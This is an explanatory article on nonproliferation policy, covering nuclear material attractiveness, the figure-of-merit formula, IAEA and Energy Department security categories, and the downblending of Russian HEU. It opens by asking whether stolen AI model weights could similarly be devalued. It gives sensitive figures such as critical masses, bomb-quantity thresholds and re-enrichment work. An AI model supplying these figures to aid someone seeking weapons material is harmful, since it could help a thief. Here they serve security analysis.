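# Making nuclear material less worth stealing, and whether the same can be done for AI model weights

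## Nuclear theft and the idea of changing the material

Nuclear theft means taking, without authority, material from which someone could make a nuclear explosive. States mostly defend against it with vaults, alarms and armed guards, but they can also alter the material so that it is of little use to a thief. This lowers what specialists call material attractiveness, which is how useful a nuclear material would be to an adversary building an explosive, given the time and difficulty of acquiring and processing it. Governments have tried to do this since the 1970s by blending down highly enriched uranium, converting research reactors to less enriched fuel, and trying to put surplus plutonium into forms that are hard to reuse. Developers of artificial intelligence now also face theft, because an intruder can copy the file containing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.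 It is an open question whether anyone can make the stolen copy worth less.

### The materials

The atoms of an element come in varieties called isotopes, which share the same chemistry but have different numbers of neutrons in the nucleus. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus tends to split, giving off energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. This chain reaction keeps going only if enough neutrons split other nuclei before escaping through the surface, and a larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The bare critical mass of a material is the mass that just sustains a chain reaction with no reflector around it to send escaping neutrons back. This mass grows as the share of uranium-235 falls, so a bomb-maker needs more uranium when that share is lower.

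Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Because uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave alike in chemical reactions, enrichment plants generally exploit the small difference in their mass, which requires large industrial facilities. Uranium above the natural level but below 20% uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and commercial power reactors commonly run on 3 to 5%. LEU above 5% is called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), though the debate about its risks mostly concerns the range from 10% to just under 20%. Uranium at 20% and above is highly enriched (HEU), and "weapon-grade" usually means 90% or more. In *Consolidation*, a study from Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom, Bunn and Harrell (2012) advise giving HEU below 40% a significantly lower priority for removal than much richer material, because a bomb takes more of it and is harder to make.

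Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Spent fuel, which has been used in a power reactor, is about 1% plutonium by weight. The rest is mostly uranium, mixed with fission products, which are the intensely radioactive fragments of split nuclei. Some countries extract the plutonium in reprocessing plants. Separated plutonium is much more attractive to a thief than spent fuel because it has a small mass and is no longer mixed with fission products.

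Plutonium also has grades, which depend largely on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, but they offer much less protection than uranium's grades do. Official assessments in the United States and elsewhere, cited by Bunn and Harrell, concluded that any state or group able to make a bomb from weapon-grade plutonium could probably make one from reactor-grade plutonium, though a terrorist bomb would likely have a lower yield. A government can therefore make uranium unsuitable for weapons by changing its isotopes, but it has to rely mainly on other barriers to protect civil plutonium stocks.

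Spent fuel from a research reactor can still be highly enriched. These reactors often use their fuel until about half the uranium-235 has split. If 90 of every 100 uranium atoms are uranium-235 at the start, 45 remain beside 10 atoms of uranium-238, so the leftover uranium is still about 82% enriched. Fuel that starts at 36% ends just above the 20% line. Spent fuel that started at 90% is still excellent bomb material, and it usually comes in small, portable pieces that are much less radioactive than spent power reactor fuel.

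### What a thief wants, and for whom

Terrorist groups cannot make HEU or plutonium themselves. The necessary plants are beyond the reach of any non-state group, according to *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), an assessment by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A group that already had HEU, however, might find the expertise to build a crude device. The assessment calls acquiring enough HEU the most difficult step, and theft would tempt such a group because it avoids the need for an industrial programme. The amounts needed are small. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of HEU as roughly enough for one explosive.

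The National Academies' *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard*, by an earlier panel on surplus weapons plutonium, distinguishes three threats: "host-nation breakout", theft for another state and theft for a subnational group. In a breakout, the country that lawfully holds the plutonium takes it back for its own arsenal. It wants hundreds or thousands of kilograms, has free access to the store, and has skilled people, good facilities and high standards for the weapons. It may also act openly. Thieves working for another state want tens of kilograms, perhaps one or two hundred. They have little time at the site and must avoid detection, but afterwards a government with laboratories can take over the work. A subnational group may want only enough for one bomb. It faces the same obstacles at the site, has the weakest facilities and must stay hidden throughout, but it would accept a crude weapon.

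Iran shows why the risk posed by the holder of a stock needs to be treated separately from the risk of theft. Before American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors have not been able to verify how much survived or where it is. In November 2026, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council again refused to send any of it abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Better Iranian guards might keep thieves out, but they would not address Washington's concern about what Iran itself might do with the uranium.

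In every case the work falls into acquiring the material, processing it into a usable form and using it in a weapon. The National Academies panel went through these stages and judged how much each "intrinsic barrier", an obstacle lying in the material or item itself, would matter against each threat. Some of its ratings for plutonium prepared for disposal were these:

| Intrinsic barrier | Stage | Host state | Theft for a state | Theft for a group |
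|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and bulk of the item | Acquire | Zero to low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low concentration of plutonium | Acquire | Zero to low | High | High |
| Radiation hazard to those taking it | Acquire | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Difficulty of taking the item apart | Process | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Difficulty of chemical separation | Process | Low | Moderate to high | High |
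| Signs by which others detect the processing | Process | Zero to moderate | Moderate to high | High |

Ratings against a host state are near the bottom of the scale because such a state has the equipment to undo most changes made to plutonium. Ratings against thieves are higher. Low concentration scores higher than bulk or radiation because it determines the size of the whole operation. At 1% plutonium by weight, thieves would need about 800 kilograms of fuel to get 8 kilograms of plutonium. Radiation gets only a moderate score, which does not fit well with the claim that a material can be self-protecting because its own radiation deters or disables people who try to take it.

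All of this is expert judgement on a four-step scale, which the panel kept coarse to avoid suggesting more precision than it had. Others have tried to rank materials by a single calculated number, called a figure of merit.

### Where each remedy acts

Removing the material acts on acquisition, and at the site in question it acts completely. There is nothing left to take.

Downblending, which mixes HEU with uranium of low enrichment until the product is LEU, hinders a thief much later, at the bomb-making stage. LEU is not especially hard to carry away, but a thief cannot build a bomb with it. Chemical processing will not turn it back into HEU, because the isotopes stay mixed throughout. The thief would need an enrichment plant, and a group that had one would have had less reason to steal. A state with its own enrichment plant could re-enrich the LEU, so downblending protects much better against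 terrorists than against the state that owns the uranium.

Chemical dilution mixes the HEU or plutonium with another substance without changing its isotopes. Typical research reactor fuel combines uranium with aluminium, and mixed-oxide fuel (MOX) combines plutonium oxide with uranium oxide. Thieves then have to carry more material and separate out the part they want. Bunn and Harrell argue that the separation adds a step and takes time, but that a group capable of making a bomb from pure metal could probably do this easier job too. The extra weight may protect the material more than the need for separation does, especially where the material is in large items that staff can count.

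A radiation barrier makes the material harder to acquire and process, because people have to keep their distance or work behind shielding. Plutonium in spent fuel already has this barrier, and engineers can add it to separated plutonium by enclosing the plutonium in glass with radioactive waste or by using it as reactor fuel. The barrier weakens as the fission products decay, whereas downblended uranium does not become more enriched on its own.

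### What this adds to guarding

The United States keeps most of its HEU at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, one of the most heavily defended stores in the world. In July 2012 three peace activists, led by an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and painted slogans on the storage building, but did not reach the uranium. Terryn (2015), in *U. S. Highly Enriched Uranium*, recounts the break-in and adds that Y-12's guards had lost all three of their "force-on-force" exercises between 2003 and 2007, with the mock terrorists reaching the HEU each time, though guard forces learn partly by losing exercises.

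Fences also do little to stop people who are allowed inside. Insiders have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage, according to *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that grades countries on nuclear security. Yet only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require employees to report suspicious behaviour. Bunn and Harrell note that almost all known thefts of HEU and plutonium involved bulk material such as powders, and that nobody had noticed it was missing until the authorities seized it.

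Guards can fail on a single night, but low-enriched uranium (LEU) is still hard to turn into a weapon after it is stolen, even if the theft goes unnoticed for a year or the government that paid the guards falls. For the same reason, the National Academies panel refused to let strong vaults make up for weak barriers in the material. If they could, the panel argued, even finished plutonium weapon cores would count as safely disposed of, given a thick enough vault and competent enough guards. The panel also saw a diplomatic benefit, because putting plutonium into a form that is hard to reuse gives other countries better evidence that a state means to disarm than improving security does.

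The same panel thought changed material would still need guards. It found the barriers in ordinary spent fuel too low for the fuel to count as adequately self-protecting, and wanted security around it to increase as the radiation fades. It also warned that changing the material usually means moving and handling it more, which gives thieves and insiders new chances to steal it. Each method has to be judged on whether the better final form is worth that added risk.

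### The case for removal

Matthew Bunn has long made a simpler argument. Bunn and Harrell write that better security can only reduce the risk of theft from a building, and that the only way to eliminate it is to remove the weapons-usable material. Each site adds another set of insiders and another possible weak point. Once a site has been cleared, keeping it safe takes no further money or vigilance.

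Their argument implies that tonnage is a poor guide to the danger. One bomb would be a catastrophe, so a store with 100 tonnes of plutonium is not dramatically riskier than a store with one tonne, and thieves will go where the material is easiest to steal. A university reactor with modest security can therefore deserve attention before a far larger military stock. The number of sites and shipments matters most, which is the reason for consolidation, the policy of keeping the material in fewer places. Consolidation raises the risk at first, because the material is exposed to attack while it is being moved. Bunn and Harrell accept this brief rise in exchange for a lasting fall, provided that both the journey and the destination are secure. Some risk remains at the destination unless someone downblends the uranium there or otherwise makes the material unusable.

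By 2024, removal efforts had cleared all HEU from 32 countries and Taiwan, according to the National Academies, and had taken more than 7,000 kilograms of weapons-usable material from over 100 facilities. Removal has slowed since 2016, the year of the last Nuclear Security Summit. The Arms Control Association's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* counts only two countries that have cleared their territory since then, and the National Academies' list has Ghana in 2017 and Nigeria in 2018. The National Academies found that 22 countries still held at least a kilogram. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *About the NTI Nuclear Security Index and Radioactive Source Security Assessment* reports the same number for the 2026 edition of the index.

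### How much there is

At the start of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU that had never been in a reactor and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. These figures come from *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of analysts who publish the standard estimates. Around 1,100 tonnes of the HEU is in weapons or available for them. The other 140 tonnes includes fuel set aside for naval and research reactors and American HEU waiting to be downblended, and only about 4 tonnes of it is in countries without nuclear weapons. By contrast, about 430 of the 570 tonnes of plutonium is not available for weapons.

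No comparable world total exists for civil HEU because few governments publish their holdings. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), France declared 5,363 kilograms for the end of 2024, about 3,750 of it unirradiated, and the United Kingdom declared 637 kilograms; Germany reported about 1.4 tonnes, mostly in irradiated fuel. According to the National Academies, 56 of the roughly 85 facilities that still ran on HEU in 2024 were in Russia.

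Governments declared about 379 tonnes of plutonium as civilian at the end of 2024, about 5 tonnes more than a year earlier. The United Kingdom held 140.9 tonnes and France 113.7, both including Japanese-owned plutonium, and Russia declared 66.1. The United States declared 49.4 tonnes, mostly surplus plutonium believed to still be in weapon components, so the "civilian" label fits part of the total only loosely. At 8 kilograms each, 379 tonnes would make about 47,000 bombs. Only about 146 tonnes was under international safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the IAEA or its European counterpart, Euratom, uses to check that material stays in civil use.

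The world's stock of highly enriched uranium is slowly shrinking, although several countries are adding to theirs. The plutonium stock keeps growing because of reprocessing. Russia and the United States together hold 79% of all weapons-usable material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026) found that security conditions were deteriorating sharply in both countries, and the United States' score fell more than any country's ever has between editions.

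## Rating how useful stolen material would be

Security planners rate nuclear materials by how useful they would be in a weapon, as well as weighing them, and give the most useful materials the strictest protection. The IAEA and the US Department of Energy use tables for these ratings. Researchers at American national laboratories use a formula called the figure of merit, which is based on a few physical properties of the material.

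### The formula

Charles Bathke of Los Alamos National Laboratory and colleagues at two other laboratories worked on the formula at the Energy Department's request. The department wanted to know how useful the products of new reprocessing methods would be to a bomb-maker. Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues (2009), in *An Assessment of the Attractiveness of Material Associated with a MOX Fuel*, give the main version, FOM1, as:

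FOM1 = 1 − log10[M/800 + Mh/4500 + (M/50)(D/500)^(1/log10 2)]

M is the bare critical mass of the metal in kilograms, and h is the heat it gives off in watts per kilogram. D is the radiation dose rate, in rads per hour, one metre from a piece weighing a fifth of M. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation.

Each term in the bracket compares an obstacle to the bomb-maker with a conventional threshold. A term equal to 1 means the obstacle is about large enough, by itself, to make the material unattractive. If the other terms are close to zero, the logarithm is also close to zero and the material scores about 1. Smaller obstacles raise the score, by one point for each tenfold decrease in the bracket's total.

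The mass term, M/800, is included because a larger critical mass makes a device bigger and harder to move. The 800 is based on the bare critical mass of uranium enriched to 20%, which is slightly under 800 kilograms. That enrichment level is the line between LEU and HEU, though where the line should be is disputed.

The heat term, Mh/4500, uses the heat from a whole critical mass because heat affects a device's shelf life and stability. The 4500 is based on plutonium containing 80% plutonium-238, an isotope hot enough to be used as a power source on spacecraft. A critical mass of this mixture gives off about 4,400 watts.

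The dose term is anchored at 500 rads per hour at one metre, which the team treats as self-protecting; the older convention was 100. The exponent is about 3.32, and because 2 to the power 3.32 is about 10, doubling the dose rate from 500 to 1,000 rads per hour makes the term ten times larger and lowers the score by a full point. The factor M/50 increases the penalty for materials with a large critical mass, since a bomb-maker would have to handle more of them.

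### Working out some scores

*Material Attractiveness and Why It Is Important* (Bathke, 2014) lists the inputs for several reference materials. The bare critical mass of 93% enriched uranium is 51.8 kilograms, so the mass term is 51.8/800, or 0.0648. That much uranium gives off less than a tenth of a watt, so the heat term is about 0.00002, and the dose term is far smaller. The sum is therefore still about 0.0648. Its logarithm is −1.19, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 2.19. For 20% enriched uranium, the critical mass is 771.8 kilograms, the sum is 0.965 and the score is 1.02. Bathke's table has 2.18 and 1.01, and the differences are too small to matter.

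| Material | Bare critical mass | Heat from that mass | Mass term | Heat term | FOM1 in Bathke's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade plutonium (94% plutonium-239) | 10.5 kg | 23.5 W | 0.013 | 0.005 | 2.73 |
| Uranium at 93% | 51.8 kg | 0.08 W | 0.065 | Under 0.001 | 2.18 |
| Reactor-grade plutonium (53% plutonium-239) | 14.4 kg | 257 W | 0.018 | 0.057 | 2.13 |
| Uranium at 20% | 771.8 kg | 0.01 W | 0.965 | Under 0.001 | 1.01 |
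| Plutonium with 80% plutonium-238 | 9.7 kg | 4,390 W | 0.012 | 0.976 | 1.01 |

The uranium scores depend almost entirely on critical mass. Lowering enrichment from 93% to 20% makes the critical mass about 15 times larger, which reduces the score by 1.17 points. Reactor-grade plutonium scores 0.6 points lower than weapons-grade, mostly because it gives off eleven times as much heat. Its critical mass is only about a third larger. Reactor-grade plutonium still scores nearly as high as 93% uranium.

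Bathke and colleagues divide the scale into four bands. Material above 2 is "preferred" for weapons and has high attractiveness. Material from 1 to 2 is "attractive", with medium attractiveness. Material below 1 is "unattractive", with low attractiveness down to 0 and very low attractiveness below that. The line at 1 matters most, because the team thinks a capable builder could make an effective weapon from anything above it. King, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *The application of a figure of merit for nuclear explosive utility*, label everything under 1 "unusable", while Bathke describes material between 0 and 1 as unattractive but possibly still usable in a weapon. Bathke's more cautious wording is easier to defend, since the 2009 team also held that any material with a critical mass needs some protection, whatever its score.

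### Attempts to spoil plutonium

In April 1946, *Time* magazine printed the claim that "denatured" plutonium would be militarily harmless and would not explode. Denaturing means adding an isotope that makes a material worse for weapons and that ordinary chemistry cannot remove. Bathke collects similar later claims, including a proposal that counts plutonium as proliferation-resistant once it contains 6% plutonium-238. The FOM1 scale requires about 80%. Plutonium from spent fuel contains up to about 8%, and the 2009 team knew of no sustainable source for the additional plutonium-238.

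Mixing plutonium with uranium is easier, but it takes more uranium than some advocates assumed. The French company AREVA at first described a half-and-half mixture from its COEX reprocessing method as unattractive. According to Bathke and colleagues, the rating for plutonium from typical spent fuel, cooled for ten years, drops below 1 only when the mixture is about 80% uranium. Natural or depleted uranium works as well as uranium from spent fuel.

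This kind of dilution raises the critical mass of the metal a thief ends up with only if the thief leaves the mixture as it is. Anyone able to reprocess it can remove the uranium and recover plutonium that scores above 2.

The score therefore depends on what the assessor assumes the adversary can do. *An Assessment of the Attractiveness of Material Associated with Thorium/Uranium and Uranium* (Bathke, Sleaford and colleagues, 2010) bases the score on the purified element when the concern is diversion by a state, and on an impure alloy when the concern is theft. If the thieves have no shielded facilities to take radioactive fuel apart, the assessor uses the dose rate of the whole fuel assembly and replaces M/50 with N/10, where N is the assembly's weight in kilograms. An assembly for an ordinary power reactor weighs about 660 kilograms, according to King and colleagues. At 500 rads per hour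 its dose term would be 66, so it could score no higher than about −0.8. The plutonium inside, once separated, might still score above 2.

The laboratories tried many other mixtures:

- Leaving neptunium, another heavy element, in with the plutonium makes no difference to the score.
- Leaving in all the elements heavier than uranium helps somewhat, but the mixture still has to be about 75% uranium before it falls below 1.
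- Keeping a fifth of the lanthanides, a group of metals among the fission products, is enough for ten-year-old fuel because they give off so much heat. Fuel makers would probably remove them before making new fuel, however.
- Burning plutonium once as MOX consumes about 30% of it but barely changes the rating of what remains. In one case the score fell from 2.49 to 2.23, and in another from 1.99 to 1.87.
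- Thorium reactors produce uranium-233, which scores about 2.7. A contaminant that forms with it, uranium-232, is highly radioactive, but the uranium-233 stays very attractive at any practical level of contamination.

None of the fuel cycles that the teams examined justified weaker protection. This was the main conclusion of Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues (2012), who wrote that they had found no "silver bullet". They also argued that planners should expect details of weapon design to become common knowledge, which would make control of the material more important as a defence. Bathke (2021), in *Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, reviewed six small reactor designs and thought that all of them needed the same security as full-sized plants. Even CAREM, an Argentine design with about a fifth of the output of some of the others, discharges 19 kilograms of plutonium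 at the end of a cycle.

A lower score can be useful even if the material still needs guards. For such cases, Bathke and colleagues advised governments in 2010 to favour a process whose product scores 1.1 over one whose product scores 2.5.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Some of these results follow from the anchors. Uranium at 20% scores about 1 because the team chose 800 kilograms, roughly its critical mass, as the divisor, so the score is no evidence that 20% is the right place for the line. Plutonium with 80% plutonium-238 scores about 1 because the heat term uses that mixture as its standard, so the finding that denaturing requires 80% mostly restates the premise. The Energy Department had reached the same view in a 1997 assessment, which the 2009 paper quotes, though a threshold based on other grounds might be somewhat different. The result for mixing plutonium with uranium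 is more informative because no anchor fixes it in advance, and the team had to calculate how the critical mass grows as uranium is added.

When two materials have close scores, their order also depends on the choice of anchors. If the mass anchor were 400 kilograms instead of 800, uranium at 93% would drop from 2.18 to about 1.9 and leave the top band. Reactor-grade plutonium, for which heat matters more, would drop only from 2.13 to just above 2 and overtake it. Large differences between materials would remain.

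Weapons experts at Los Alamos and Livermore reviewed the formula and agreed that it captures the dominant factors as well as an unclassified formula can. They also found some smaller factors that it leaves out. The published papers do not list these, so outsiders cannot check everything that might affect a score.

The choice that most affects the ratings is whether to count stray neutrons. Some plutonium isotopes split spontaneously and release neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. Bathke and colleagues account for this in an alternative formula, FOM2, which adds the term MS/6,800,000 to the bracket, where S is the number of these neutrons each kilogram releases per second. They use reactor-grade plutonium as the reference for setting the constant. With the neutron rates in Bathke's table, weapons-grade plutonium falls from 2.73 to about 1.9, and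 reactor-grade plutonium from 2.13 to just under 1. Uranium at 93% hardly changes, so it ranks first under FOM2. Denaturing also looks far easier, because 8% plutonium-238 is enough to bring plutonium below 1.

The team nevertheless advises using FOM1 for all security planning. A terrorist group would accept any nuclear yield, since even a poor one would usually far exceed that of conventional explosives. A technically advanced state could limit the effect of the neutrons. FOM2 applies only to the few less advanced states that want a reliably high yield, and guards cannot assume that a thief is working for one of them. Bathke and colleagues suspect that some people came to think reactor-grade plutonium useless for bombs because they applied the neutron penalty to every kind of weapon. Their case for FOM1 is persuasive for theft, because wrongly dismissing a material would do much more harm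 than guarding it too well.

FOM1 also doesn't account for how much material there is or how hard it would be to extract. King and colleagues at Livermore encountered this problem when they assessed a proposed fusion-fission reactor that would burn weapons-grade plutonium in small pebbles. After nearly six years of burning, the remaining plutonium would still score above 1. But a thief would need about 20 tonnes of pebbles to collect enough for one bomb, and about a year later the entire reactor would contain less than one bomb's worth. They proposed calling the score "nuclear explosives utility" and treating it as one part of attractiveness.

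As a first step towards a fuller measure, King and colleagues suggested multiplying FOM1 by a number that rises from 0 to 1 with the quantity available. They used an S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution, centred on one bomb's worth. In their example the number is about 0.02 for half a bomb's worth, 0.5 for one bomb's worth and 0.98 for one and a half times as much. These settings look too lenient, because a store holding exactly enough weapons-grade plutonium for one bomb would score about 1.4 instead of 2.73, which would rate it as only moderately tempting. King and colleagues said that others might choose different settings, and that nobody had yet published a way to combine all the factors.

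### The tables in official use

Official tables deal with quantity more simply, by setting thresholds in kilograms. The IAEA sorts material into three categories, with the strictest protection for Category I. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civil nuclear sites, reproduces the thresholds in *Appendix M to Part 110* (1978), last amended in 2014. For material that has not been in a reactor, they include:

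| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium at 20% or above | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium from 10% to under 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium above natural but under 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

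The table exempts plutonium with more than 80% plutonium-238 but otherwise treats all plutonium alike. It also does not account for chemical form or dilution.

The Energy Department's table does allow for them. Its purpose is to apply the most control to material that would work best in a nuclear explosive. The current version is in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order that took effect as policy in August 2026. The order gives individual sites more freedom in how they protect material, but it keeps the thresholds from the department's earlier *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023). An assessor first assigns an attractiveness level from A to E and then uses the quantity to find the category. For plutonium the thresholds are as follows, with the FOM1 band that Bathke and colleagues match to each level:

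| Level and examples | FOM1 band | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: assembled weapons | None | Any amount | None | None |
| B: metal and other pure products | Above 2 | 2 kg or more | 0.4 to under 2 kg | 0.2 to under 0.4 kg |
| C: oxides, fuel assemblies, alloys | 1 to 2 | 6 kg or more | 2 to under 6 kg | 0.4 to under 2 kg |
| D: weak solutions, residues needing extensive reprocessing | 0 to 1 | None | 16 kg or more | 3 to under 16 kg |
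| E: highly irradiated forms, very weak solutions | Below 0 | None | None | None |

Smaller amounts fall into a fourth category, as does everything at level E that is large enough to report.

Under the department's system, the category of five kilograms of plutonium depends on its form. As metal, it is level B and falls in Category I. As oxide powder, it is level C and falls in Category II. Diluted to level D, it falls in Category III. Solids at level D must be less than 10% plutonium by weight, according to *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security* (Horowitz, 2025), so the five kilograms would be mixed into more than 50 kilograms of material. The IAEA's table would put the plutonium in Category I in all these forms, provided it was unirradiated.

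The 10% cut-off is stricter than the figure of merit, which gives a mixture of 20% plutonium and 80% uranium a score of about 1. The stricter limit makes sense if the department wants a safety margin against thieves who can do some chemistry. The levels also reflect how much work a thief would still have to do. Level B material needs only mechanical steps such as casting, level C converts easily to metal, and level D takes longer or needs more complex processing.

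In 2015 the NRC's staff proposed looser security requirements for diluted material at civil sites too. A site with ordinary Category I material would have to prevent thieves from removing it, keep roughly ten armed tactical responders inside the protected area at all times, and ensure that nobody worked alone near the material. For solids containing 1% to 10% plutonium, a site would have to detect an attempted theft at once and delay the thieves long enough for the local police to recover the material. It would still need armed guards, but there would be no minimum number. The NRC never finalised the proposal.

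Horowitz, of Sandia National Laboratories, thinks rules of this kind might be justified for reprocessing plants whose products are dilute enough. This is in some tension with the "no silver bullet" conclusion, though the two positions address somewhat different questions. Bathke and colleagues looked at whole processes, and in one of them the material partway through was more attractive than the final product. A table that rates each item separately can allow lighter protection for the final product and keep full protection for the earlier step. The case for lighter protection also assumes that someone notices a theft immediately, before the thieves have done the chemical separation. Past thefts of bulk material give reason to doubt that assumption, because most went unnoticed until the authorities seized the material.

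The two official tables differ most over uranium enriched to just under 20%. A tonne of uranium enriched to 19.75% contains about 197 kilograms of uranium-235, which puts it well inside the IAEA's Category II. The U.S. Department of Energy assigns uranium enriched to less than 20% to level E in any form and quantity, so the same tonne falls into its lowest category. However many tonnes an Energy Department site holds, it no longer has any Category I uranium once it has blended all its HEU down to below 20%.

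## Blending highly enriched uranium down

Downblending begins when a government declares some of its HEU surplus. Technicians measure what the material contains, then choose a chemical form for blending and a blendstock, the less enriched uranium that will dilute the HEU. They mix the HEU with the blendstock and check the product. The owner then sells it as reactor fuel or stores it. In the largest such programme, Russia blended down 500 tonnes of HEU from its weapons stock between 1995 and 2013 and sold the product to the United States.

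### How much blendstock it takes

Mixing neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the product contains as much of it as the HEU and the blendstock did together. If x is the share of uranium-235 in each material, it follows that:

Blendstock per kg of HEU = (x_HEU − x_product) / (x_product − x_blendstock)

Russia diluted HEU enriched to about 90% with blendstock enriched to 1.5%, aiming for a product at about 4.4%, which suits ordinary power reactors. The HEU was 85.6 percentage points above that target and the blendstock 2.9 points below it, so each kilogram of HEU needed about 29.5 kilograms of blendstock (85.6 divided by 2.9) and made about 30.5 kilograms of LEU. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Options for Expanding Conversion of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2010) lists yearly flows for one Russian plant in the same ratio, 8.2 tonnes of HEU and 242.1 tonnes of blendstock.

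HALEU needs far less dilution. Blending one kilogram of 93% enriched HEU down to 19.75% takes about 3.85 kilograms of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and produces about 4.85 kilograms of HALEU. The ratio is (93 − 19.75) / (19.75 − 0.711).

Even this smaller change makes a large difference to a bomb-maker. A bare critical mass of uranium enriched to 93% is 51.8 kilograms. Diluting that amount to 20% with natural uranium produces about 248 kilograms, only a third of the bare critical mass at 20%, which is about 772 kilograms. A thief who stole it all would have to carry nearly five times the weight and would still need two more batches of the same size to have a bare critical mass.

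### Preparing and mixing the uranium

The 1993 agreement between Russia and the United States set the Russian surplus at 500 tonnes of HEU. The isotopic make-up of this HEU was secret, and *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, by two former Russian officials (Pavlov and Rybachenkov, 2013), gives this as the reason Russia refused to have the uranium blended on American soil. Blending at home also gave Russian plants work and meant only LEU had to cross the ocean.

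Surplus HEU is often contaminated with unwanted isotopes. Uranium-234 is lighter than uranium-235, so enrichment concentrates it even more strongly. Uranium-236 forms in reactors and turns up in HEU made from recycled fuel. It absorbs neutrons, so fuel containing it needs extra uranium-235 to compensate (WISE Uranium Project, *Uranium Downblending*). Some of the first Russian shipments also contained traces of plutonium. Most Soviet HEU was reportedly made from the fuel of plutonium-production reactors. In 1996, Russia added a purification step to meet the American industry's standards.

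Russia used 1.5% blendstock to meet a limit on uranium-234. The fuel standard of the time allowed less than 10 milligrams of it per gram of uranium-235. Because the limit is a ratio between these two isotopes, adding uranium-238 does nothing to meet it. Russia needed blendstock that would add uranium-235 with very little uranium-234, so its plants made it by enriching depleted uranium to 1.5%. Depleted uranium is left over from past enrichment, which removes an even larger share of the uranium-234 than of the uranium-235. The blendstock supplied about a third of the uranium-235 in the final mixture, enough to bring the ratio within the limit.

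This blendstock was expensive because making it used so much enrichment capacity. The plant at Zelenogorsk spent about half its capacity on it, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work*. That suited Russia in the 1990s, when its plants were short of orders, but as demand for enrichment grew it became hard to blend more than 30 tonnes of HEU a year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative studied ways around this limit, including blending in two stages, first to 19% and later to reactor enrichment. By the formula above, the first stage needs about 4 kilograms of 1.5% blendstock per kilogram of HEU, so the same supply of blendstock could take about seven times as much material out of the highly enriched range. When the study came out in 2010, the programme had too few years left to justify building the facilities.

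Plants can mix uranium as a solution, as molten metal or as a gas, and Russia chose gas. Workers cut the metal weapon parts into shavings, turned these into oxide, purified the oxide and converted it into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. Two pipes carried the HEU and the blendstock to a junction where they mixed, and a third carried away the LEU. After laboratory checks, the LEU went into cylinders holding about 1.5 tonnes each.

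All this handling gives insiders a chance to steal, because shavings and powder are harder to keep track of than metal parts. No single Russian site could both store and blend all the HEU, so the programme also had to move it between sites. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, 15 tonnes a year left the Mayak site as oxide and another 15.2 tonnes went from Seversk to the Urals plant as hexafluoride. The programme therefore shipped about 30 tonnes of HEU a year, as much as it blended, and the danger of theft lasted until the uranium reached the blending junction.

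### Who can reverse it

Turning LEU back into HEU takes an enrichment plant, because chemical processing cannot separate the isotopes. A terrorist group has no such plant, but for a state that has one, most of the enrichment work is already done.

Enrichment companies measure effort in separative work units (SWU). The standard formula gives these amounts for producing one kilogram of uranium at 93%:

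| Starting material | Amount needed | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 226 kg | 200 SWU |
| LEU at 4.4% | 25 kg | 49 SWU |
| LEU at 20% | 4.8 kg | 17 SWU |

The first row assumes that the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, and the other two assume that what remains is equivalent to natural uranium. The work falls so steeply because enrichment mostly means removing uranium-238. By the time uranium reaches 20%, the plant has discarded all but about 5 of the original 226 kilograms. More than 90% of the work is done by then, and about three quarters is done by 4.4%. Blending all the way down to power-reactor fuel therefore leaves a state with about three times as much work to do as stopping at 20%.

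American plans for naval fuel follow the same arithmetic. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes them in *Nuclear Fuel* (2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the weapons stockpile, intends to make LEU, enrich it to HALEU, and then enrich the HALEU to HEU in a separate plant in Tennessee. That plant is to have a capacity of 50,000 SWU a year, compared with the 1.2 million that naval fuel will require in all. A plant of that size could in principle turn the 248 kilograms in the earlier example back into 51.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93% in about a week.

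Russia took this possibility seriously when it sold its LEU. The agreement gave Russian inspectors the right to check that American companies made the uranium into reactor fuel and did not enrich it again for weapons. The inspectors visited American sites seven times between 1996 and 1998.

### The Russian purchase

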